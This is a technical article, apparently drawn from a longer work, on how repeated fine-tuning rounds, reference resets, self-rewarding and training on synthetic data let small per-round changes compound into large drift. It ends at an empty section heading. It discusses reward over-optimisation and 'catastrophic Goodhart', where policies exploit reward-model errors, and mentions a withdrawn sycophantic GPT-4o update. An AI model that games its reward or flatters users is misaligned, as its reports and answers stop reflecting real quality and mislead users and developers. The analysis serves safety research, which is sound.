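Training algorithms also limit how far each update can move the policy from the version just before it. Trust region policy optimisation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, sets a maximum KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, replaces that limit with clipping. It computes the ratio ρ between an answer's new and old probabilities and maximises

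min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer did than expected. With ε = 0.2, a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not make it impossible, because training on other answers can still push the ratio past the limit.

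*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, distinguishes clipping, which compares the policy with a recent snapshot of itself, from the KL penalty, which compares it with a fixed reference. Developers update the snapshot as training continues, so clipping bounds the change per step. If a single-token answer starts with a probability of 0.01, and that probability rises by 20% with each update, it passes one half after 22 updates.

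### How resets weaken the penalty

Clipping makes no promise about total change, but a KL penalty seems to make one. Whether it keeps that promise depends on the reference. Suppose that a developer starts with the policy π₀, trains it to the exact solution, makes the result the new reference and trains again with the same reward. The first two rounds give

π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(r/β),
π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π₀·exp(2r/β).

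Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so after T rounds

π_T ∝ π₀·exp(Tr/β).

Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each of T rounds gives the same result as a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/T. Ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1. As T grows, the effective penalty approaches zero and the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. If the reference stays at π₀, every round has the same solution, proportional to π₀·exp(r/β).

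Suppose the reward model overrates a flawed answer, which might flatter the user like the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The original policy gives the flawed answer with probability 0.01 and a sound one with probability 0.99. The reward model scores the flawed answer 1 and the sound one 0, and β is 1. After T rounds with resets, the odds of the flawed answer are e^T/99.

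| Rounds | Probability, fixed reference | Probability, with resets | KL in this round, with resets | Sum of KL so far | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.331 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.600 | 0.123 | 0.314 | 2.093 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.917 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 3.939 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.492 | 4.556 |

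With a fixed reference, the flawed answer's probability stays at 0.027. When the reference is reset each round, the probability passes one half in round 5 and reaches 0.996 by round 10. No round moves the policy by more than about 0.13 nats, yet the final policy is about 4.6 nats from the original. That is nine times the sum of the per-round divergences, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

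A hard limit of 0.13 nats per round would not have prevented any of this, because when all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the exact solution never moves by more than 0.125 nats in a round, whatever the answers are. Watching the size of each step would also mislead the developer. The largest step comes in round 5, and by round 10 the steps are so small that training seems to have settled safely, even though the flaw has almost completely taken over.

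Starting with a rarer flaw doesn't help much. A flawed answer whose probability starts at one in a million passes one half in round 14 instead of round 5. A stronger penalty delays this in proportion to β, so β = 10 moves it from round 5 to round 46.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that deliberately moves the reference. When training and answer generation run in parallel, the answers come from a slightly older checkpoint, which the method uses as the reference. This saves the memory of a separate reference model and removes the need for clipping, but the penalty soon no longer involves the original policy. The paper derives the method and leaves large-scale tests to later work.

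### How far a reward model can guide training

The example assumes that the reward model favours a flaw from the start. In practice, training against a reward model usually improves quality, as people would judge it, for a while. Quality then often declines even though the learned reward keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, which is called over-optimisation.

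In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with a simulation. They treated the score of a large "gold" reward model as true quality, used its judgements in place of human ones to train smaller reward models, and trained policies against those. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times larger. In nats, that is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. If quality peaks at 20 nats, the whole gain has gone by about 148.

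If resets let small steps add up in the same direction, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. On this curve, a policy whose quality peaks in round 4 would return to its starting quality around round 11, even if every round's step were the same size.

The simulation also tested a KL penalty against the fixed reference. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but didn't measurably raise the gold score. The penalty could limit how far the policy moved without making the movement more useful, and stopping training earlier would also limit the distance.

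Methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score with the policy's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The same curve fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which models often over-optimise, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

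Developers cannot use either curve to predict where the peak will be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not examine how much divergence a certain amount of preference data can support. Knowing this would let developers set a principled limit on cumulative divergence, measured in nats from the original policy.

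### Fresh labels in every round

Developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model before each round. If the reward in round t is r_t, the policy after T rounds with resets is

π_T ∝ π₀·exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β).

Errors in the reward model therefore add up like the steps in the opening arithmetic. Over T rounds, their total grows as T if the same errors recur in every round, and as √T if they are independent. The correct part of the reward grows as T, so fresh labels can make repeated training more reliable by making the errors more independent. Fresh labels don't help when raters prefer the flaw, because every new reward model then learns the same error.

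Correcting the reward model to score the flawed and sound answers equally reverses the drift if the reference is fixed, but not if it is reset each round. Suppose the developer makes this correction after five rounds. With a fixed reference, the next round returns the flawed answer's probability to 0.01. With resets, it stays at 0.60, because the current policy is now the reference and equal scores don't move the policy away from it. To undo the damage in five more rounds, the reward model would have to score the flawed answer a full point below the sound one in each round.

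Correcting a flaw late also leaves less data to learn from, because new labels are most useful while flawed and sound answers are both still common. Suppose the developer samples two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If each answer has a 0.01 probability of containing the flaw, about 20 pairs contrast a flawed answer with a sound one. At 0.60, about 480 pairs do. At 0.996, only about eight do, because both answers in nearly every pair have the flaw.

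Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared fixed and moving starting points over four rounds. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million, and used a gold reward model with 7 billion to stand in for human raters. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They began each round in one of three ways:

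- from the original policy, which also served as the KL reference;
- from the latest policy, which became the new reference;
- from a blend of the previous starting point and the latest policy, with the blend as the reference.

Restarting from the original policy each round worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats, though it took more compute every round.

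Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. Divergence carried over from one round to the next. Despite fresh labels every round, the policy over-optimised again in round 2, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. With the same way of combining preference data, policies that restarted from the original improved in every round. Blending produced steady gains on average but did not catch up with restarting, and the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. The blended starting point moves more slowly than the latest policy, but nothing pulls it back to the original.

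These results support a fixed starting point more clearly than a fixed penalty. Wolf and colleagues changed the starting point and the reference together, and their β was only 0.0001, so 200 nats of divergence reduced the reward by just 0.02 points. The restart, which undoes all previous drift, probably mattered much more than the penalty. The experiment also used small models and simulated raters, and they found that blending worked better with larger reward models of 160 million parameters.

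Over-optimisation persisted even with fresh labels and restarts. Gains shrank after three rounds. In every round, including the last, the distribution of learned scores moved away from the distribution of gold scores at high divergences, although their averages had come closer together.

### Why reasoning models reset or drop the penalty

A fixed reference limits good answers as much as bad ones. If the answer that starts at a probability of 0.01 is the only correct one, the formula still caps it at 0.027. Developers who train models to reason have therefore often reset the reference or removed the penalty. Their rewards usually come from programs that check mathematical answers or run code against tests, which leaves fewer errors for the model to exploit.

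*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. The objective includes clipping relative to a recent snapshot of the model and a KL penalty relative to a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the snapshot every 16 steps and the reference every 400. The 10,400-step run therefore used 26 references, and the original model was the reference only for the first 400 steps.

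DeepSeek set β to 0.001. If every 400-step stretch had reached its exact solution with the same reward, the effective penalty at the end would have been 26 times weaker. The real effect was probably smaller, because 400 steps may not be enough to reach the solution and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. DeepSeek updated the reference because a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and the updates let it explore while training remained stable.

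The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also began to mix English and Chinese and became hard to read, and the rewards for correct and well-formatted answers did nothing to prevent this. When DeepSeek trained the full R1 model, it added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek did not compare this reward with a fixed reference, so it is unclear whether a fixed reference would have prevented the mixing.

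DeepSeek also loosened the clipping in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1. It set ε to 10, which lets the probability ratio rise to 11 before clipping takes effect. The lower limit, 1 − 10, has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeek explains that a smaller ε would have cut off the training signal for many tokens, while a larger one could make training unstable.

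It was much more careful with learned rewards. In the second reinforcement learning stage, it used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead the model to exploit faults in the reward model. This set a cumulative limit on training with those rewards. If the reference model was still reset every 400 steps, at most one reset fell within that period, so the effects of the preference rewards had little chance to compound.

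NVIDIA makes a more detailed case for resets in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight consecutive runs with β = 0.0001. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss and leave little room for further learning, so NVIDIA would replace the reference with a recent snapshot and clear the optimiser's stored state. The final model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format.

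When NVIDIA extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores rose again. This suggests that resets can restart progress, but it does not show that changing the reference caused the improvement, because clearing the optimiser may also have helped. Later runs also changed the training data, the rewards, the number of sampled answers or the maximum length, and none kept the original reference while making the same changes.

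NVIDIA reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and sometimes when the KL divergence jumped. This timing is a concern for anyone who wants to limit drift, because a jump in KL can signal drift, and a reset returns the reading to zero without moving the model back. To preserve that warning, a developer would need to keep measuring divergence from the original model after it stops being the training reference.

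Others remove the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0 for up to 1,000 steps, so clipping is the only explicit limit left. NVIDIA notes that several groups had argued for dropping the penalty because models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. NVIDIA suggests that dropping it suits raw pretrained models better than models that can already reason well. In its own tests, even β = 0.0001 slowed the loss of variety in the model's answers.

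### A fixed penalty that allows improvement

In the idealised case, a smaller β can achieve anything that resetting the reference can. A developer who wants the result of ten rounds at β = 1 can keep the original reference and set β to 0.1, which makes the final limit explicit. In practice, resets may make training more stable because each round starts close to its reference.

A developer can keep that advantage and still limit the total by using two penalties, one relative to the latest policy and one relative to the original:

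E_π[r(y)] − β₁·KL(π‖π_latest) − β₀·KL(π‖π₀).

If the reward stays the same, the policy approaches π₀·exp(r/β₀) over repeated rounds, and β₁ affects only how quickly it gets there. With β₀ and β₁ both set to 1, the flawed answer's probability approaches 0.027 without exceeding it. The penalty on distance from the original policy acts like the fraction λ in the recurrence for self-correcting drift, because it removes part of the existing drift each round. GRPO's combination of clipping and a KL penalty has a similar form as long as the KL reference stays fixed.

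A fixed reference sets a fixed limit on drift, but if the penalty β is small, that limit can be far too loose to help. In the two-answer example, if β is below about 0.22, the probability of the flawed answer exceeds one half in the first round. At the values used in these reasoning experiments, 0.001 and 0.0001, the exact solution would make the flawed answer all but certain.

### When the reward has extreme errors

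A KL penalty can also fail at any value of β. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards that equal true usefulness plus an error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially with size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. Errors above 10,000 then occur in one answer in 100 million. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, is only 0.13 nats from the reference but gains at least 100 points of average reward. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million 0.1% of the time, it gains at least 1,000 points and is only 0.02 nats from the reference. Whatever β is, a policy can keep raising its penalised reward by shifting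 probability to answers with rarer and larger errors. In the exact solution, Z becomes infinite, so there is no best policy.

Such a policy may be no more useful than the original, since its extra reward comes entirely from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they proved that if the errors are light-tailed, the best policies can become arbitrarily useful as the developer relaxes the penalty.

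The failure concerns usefulness more than drift. The policy at 0.13 nats still behaves like the original 99% of the time, so a small KL divergence still limits how often users see a change. But a high reward no longer indicates any improvement, and the few changed answers could be very bad. When Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

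### Whether low-rank updates limit KL

Some developers drop the penalty and rely on LoRA's limit on the rank of each weight change. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that limit alone keeps a policy near its reference. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics for 300 steps, using ranks from 4 to 128.

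KL divergence rose with rank and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. For the Gemma model, divergence at rank 16 was at most a tenth of that under full fine-tuning, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.05 lowered it only a little more. Full fine-tuning collapsed to a reward of zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it, whereas the rank-16 runs reached almost 4.0 either way. Full fine-tuning therefore needed the penalty's fixed reference, at least with these settings.

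Rottman and colleagues also proved an upper bound on KL divergence for a single-layer network. The bound increases with rank, but it grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps, so it barely constrains long runs. Rank also has little effect on the bound's main term, (2√r + √d + √k)², where r is the rank and d and k are the dimensions of the matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases this term by only 30%. The bound therefore doesn't explain the tenfold differences in the experiments.

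Those experiments used one random seed and one short run per setting. Merging each round's adapter into the model moves the starting point for the next round, just as resetting the reference does.

### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own answers, so there is no outside signal to correct it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. In each round, the latest model is both the source of the reward and the KL reference.

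Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, the exponent on the original probabilities doubles every round, whereas a fixed outside reward adds the same amount to the exponent each round. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with 0.35 and a third answer with 0.25. The wrong answer's probability rises to 0.46 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.99 after five. In the exact solution, the most likely answer stays the most likely, so the original model's most likely answer determines the outcome.

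The guarantee that Fu and colleagues prove is about confidence. They measure the initial model's lack of confidence by κ₀, the average of one divided by the probability of its top answer. If every top answer has a probability of 0.01, κ₀ is 100. They bound how often the final model gives its own top answer a probability below a chosen level. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1/√n)·[1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

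where n is the number of training examples per round and c is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round. The part that contains κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor initial model.

That conclusion is too strong, because the other part of the bound also depends on the initial model. The rounds that define c include the starting one, so 1/c is at least κ₀. The part that stays constant is therefore at least √κ₀, and the bound never becomes independent of the model's initial confidence.

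Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to an outside preference. Self-rewarding training makes the model more confident in its original top answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A fixed reference would limit how probable a wrong answer could become, but replacing it with the right one would require outside labels or checks.

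## Training each model on the output of the last

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, either on purpose or because the data they collected from the web includes it. In the simplest case, a developer fits a model to a dataset, samples a new dataset from the model, trains the next model on those samples, and repeats. Each model is close to the one before it, but a finite sample never matches its source exactly, and the next model learns the sample's errors.

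### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Suppose the original data come from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². A developer draws n values, fits a new Gaussian to them, draws n values from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄. For any sample,

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The expected value of the left side is nσ² and that of the last term is σ², so the middle term's is (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ², and each later generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor.

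With n = 100, the expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and to 0.004% after 1,000. Each generation differs from the last by only about 0.01 nats on average, so almost none would exceed a limit of 0.1 nats per generation.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, while a few runs with growing variance keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many runs therefore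 give little guidance to a developer who can afford only one.

When the data are separate items, rare ones disappear first. An item that appears once in a large dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of the same size. A model that only copies frequencies can then never produce it again.

### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare events. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

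They tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. After fine-tuning it on a set of Wikipedia articles, they split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

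Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, though these runs used ten passes through the data instead of five. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

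Some of the damage probably came from how Shumailov and colleagues generated text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling in proportion to probability. This removes unusual text at every generation, in addition to the losses from finite samples.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. They either replaced the data, training the next model on the new stories alone, or accumulated it, training on the original stories plus everything generated so far. In a further test, they replaced the data but made each generated dataset as large as the accumulated one. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories,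 where lower is better.

| Model | 1st generation | 4th, accumulated | 4th, replaced | 4th, replaced with larger datasets | 10th, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| The same, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested | not tested |

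The rise in loss from 1.82 to 2.91 triples the perplexity. Low-temperature sampling, which favours probable words much as beam search does, made replacement far more damaging. Accumulation lowered the loss in every case, but the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, so the comparison does not show that generated stories are as useful as original ones.

Each generation started from newly initialised weights, so drift could pass from one generation to the next only through the data. Restarting had worked well in Wolf and colleagues' preference experiments because an outside judge supplied fresh labels in every round. Here, the only outside information is the original dataset. It does not have to be written by humans (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories), but any faults in it become part of the reference.

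Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated faces.

### Why the error stops growing in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, extending an analysis of replacement by Dohmatob and colleagues. The true rule is y = x·w* + noise, where x has d components and the noise has variance σ². The matrix X holds T examples of x. Least squares turns a list of answers Y into fitted weights AY, where A = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Since AX is the identity matrix, the first fit is

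ŵ₁ = A(Xw* + E₁) = w* + AE₁,

where E₁ is the noise in the original answers. Each model then generates new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance.

Under replacement, model n sees only the answers from model n − 1:

ŵₙ = A(Xŵₙ₋₁ + Eₙ) = ŵₙ₋₁ + AEₙ.

Each generation adds a noise term at full strength. The terms are independent with mean zero, so their expected squared lengths add. After n generations, the expected squared error is therefore nc, where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the expected squared error of the first model.

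Under accumulation, the inputs are the same in every batch, so the fit to the pooled data is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n − 1 batches together give ŵₙ₋₁, and the new batch on its own would give ŵₙ₋₁ + AEₙ. Therefore

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + AEₙ]/n = ŵₙ₋₁ + AEₙ/n.

The noise from generation i now enters at a strength of 1/i and adds c/i² to the expected squared error. The total is

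c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c·π²/6,

so it never exceeds about 1.645 times the first model's error. If the developer replaces the data but enlarges each dataset in proportion to n, the terms are c/i instead, and the total grows with the logarithm of n.

| Generations | Replaced | Replaced with larger datasets | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
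| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

The result for accumulation depends on these assumptions:

- The true relationship is linear, and T is at least d + 2.
- The components of x are independent Gaussians with equal variance.
- Models generate only the answers, and every generation reuses the same inputs.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent, with mean zero and the same variance in each generation.
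- Every generation adds T examples, and training weights all examples equally.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Context Collapse* (2026) allows the inputs to vary and proves that the error stays bounded in almost every run, not just on average. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the constant π²/6 to other statistical models. In the Gaussian example, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues prove in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024) that if a developer keeps all the data and adds n = 100 samples per generation, the expected variance settles at 98.4% of the original. The mean's expected squared error settles at about 1.64 times its value after the first fit, which is close to π²/6.

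### Errors that every generation shares

In the formula for accumulation, the previous weights ŵₙ₋₁ have a coefficient of 1, so nothing pulls the model back towards w*. Drift stays bounded only because the steps are independent and shrink as 1/n.

The bound fails if the steps share a direction. Suppose every generated batch has the same fault, perhaps because the developer always samples at a low temperature, and that this fault alone would shift the fitted weights by b. Replacement shifts them by 99b after 100 generations. Accumulation shifts them by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) after n generations, which is about 4.2b after 100 and 6.5b after 1,000, and grows without limit. This growth is too slow for the low-temperature test to have revealed it in four accumulated generations.

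Keeping a fixed share α of original data in every training set pulls each model back toward the original data. The shift then follows eₙ = (1 − α)(eₙ₋₁ + b), which is the recurrence for self-correcting drift with λ = 1 − α, and it never exceeds b(1 − α)/α. That limit is b if half the data are original and 9b if a tenth are. Plain accumulation would take about 12,000 generations to reach 9b.

The original data therefore limit drift in this loop, to a degree that depends on their weight in training. Under accumulation that weight falls to 1/n. The older synthetic data also slow the drift, but only while each new batch is small compared with the archive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which models collapsed despite accumulation, apparently only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as had accumulated so far.

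Even independent errors can be dangerous if the model responds abruptly to small changes in its data. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum-likelihood training on accumulated data. For models whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters, they prove that the error stays of order 1/√n, where n is now the number of samples per generation, even as the share of original data approaches zero. For this bound to hold, n needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

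Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models without this smoothness. With 10,000 samples, the first model is almost certainly within a total variation of 0.001 of the truth, yet the second has a fixed chance of being far from it, even though its training set still includes all the original data. The first model gives a tiny probability to a region that contains no real data. If one generated sample lands there, the second model puts a tall spike on it and gives the region far too much probability. The example is artificial, but a developer who checked only the first model would not have detected the problem.

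### Different definitions of collapse

Researchers have read the same results in opposite ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse because the error had stopped rising.

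The regression result is just as ambiguous. Error that levels off at 1.645 times its first value is not collapse if collapse means unlimited growth. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares that error with the error from training on the same amount of real data. By generation 100, the model has trained on 100 times as much data as the first one. If all of that data were real, the error would be about a hundredth of the first model's, so the model's actual error is more than 160 times higher than it would have been with real data. A bound on drift from the first model therefore doesn't show that the added data were useful.

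Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that in Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian theorem, the expected distance from the original diverges because the fitted mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. This divergence is again in the average over runs. In almost every run, the mean eventually settles, because each shift is proportional to the current spread and the variance collapses.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that collapse will make future models useless, since developers keep old data and filter new data. In a simple model that copies frequencies, the number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset, so for web-scale text it could be trillions. Rare items can vanish much sooner, however, and the researchers expect some real data in the tails to be lost, though they cannot say how much.

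### Fixed budgets and the share of real data

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with each generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a setup in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of constant size. In five settings, including language-model training, the loss fell between the losses for replacement and full accumulation, and it usually levelled off. It probably levelled off because, although each model adds new error from its small subset, its output makes up only a small part of the growing pool.

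They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on different mixtures of real and generated answers. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones lowered the loss on real data. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised the loss. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in loss, while the proportion of real examples explained 34%, so a developer who specifies only the proportion omits the better predictor.

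Theoretical results differ on how large a share of real data is enough. Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, find that a constant proportion ensures convergence in the setting they analyse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed proportions are insufficient and that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The two findings may be compatible, because a small share can bound drift at a level too high to be useful, like the 9b above. In image-generating diffusion models, the real data must also offset systematic errors. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that cutting the generation process short introduces enough error on its own to cause progressive drift. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output remained stable when 90% of each generation's data were fresh and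 real.

Larger language-model experiments are more encouraging, but most cover a single round. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) trained models on 21 billion tokens, varying the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, and every mixture beat raw web text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation from mixing in rephrased web pages, but found signs of collapse with newly generated textbooks. Rephrased text starts from a real document, so it contains information from the original.

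The quality of the generator matters too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) used text from DistilGPT-2, a small, old model, and found that synthetic shares of 30%, 60% and 90% all gave a higher loss than real text alone. Training first on high-quality synthetic text and then only on real text gave a lower loss than real text alone, perhaps because the real data had full weight at the end.

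These results each cover a single round, so they don't show what would happen in later generations. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance held up over one to three rounds with 10% to 20% synthetic data. Under the regression formulas, even full replacement would only triple the error in three rounds, so short tests like this cannot distinguish bounded drift from slow growth.

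### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually discard poor samples before training on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this filtering in linear regression. The verifier accepts a generated example if its answer is close enough to what the verifier's own weights, θ_c, would predict. The paper proves that filtering can multiply the model's expected distance from θ_c by a factor ρ < 1 in every round, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but still to θ_c.

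Filtering therefore bounds drift around the verifier's beliefs rather than the truth. Suppose the correct value of a weight is 0, the first model's value is 1, the verifier's is −0.3, and ρ is 0.9. The model's error falls almost to zero after 14 rounds, then grows in the other direction and reaches 0.28 after 40. A developer who stopped testing at round 14 would conclude that the filter worked perfectly.

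Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a strong verifier, its best score on FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. Without filtering, it got much worse.

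When Yi and colleagues kept only the best eighth of the news summaries generated by SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the model improved over several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, its score fluctuated around the starting level over 15 rounds. It did not collapse, perhaps because the articles stayed real and the model generated only the summaries.

Both tests still depended on original data. The strong image verifier had trained on 60,000 real digits, and the summary filter scored each output against a reference summary from the original dataset. A fixed verifier can therefore preserve the influence of original data that the generator no longer trains on. But if the latest model scores its own samples, as in self-rewarding training, θ_c moves with the model and the limit disappears.

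*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines several of these protections. In each round, its method generates new questions, has a strong verified labeller answer them, and adds the questions and answers to all the earlier data, including the original set. It then fine-tunes the same base model again instead of the latest one, so errors in the previous model's weights can affect the next model only by influencing which questions enter the training data.

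## Re-checking a deployed model after many small updates

Companies keep updating chat models after release, and one update can include many changes. In the year or so to May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. For each one, it often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. An update that passed this process in April 2025 was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

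### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

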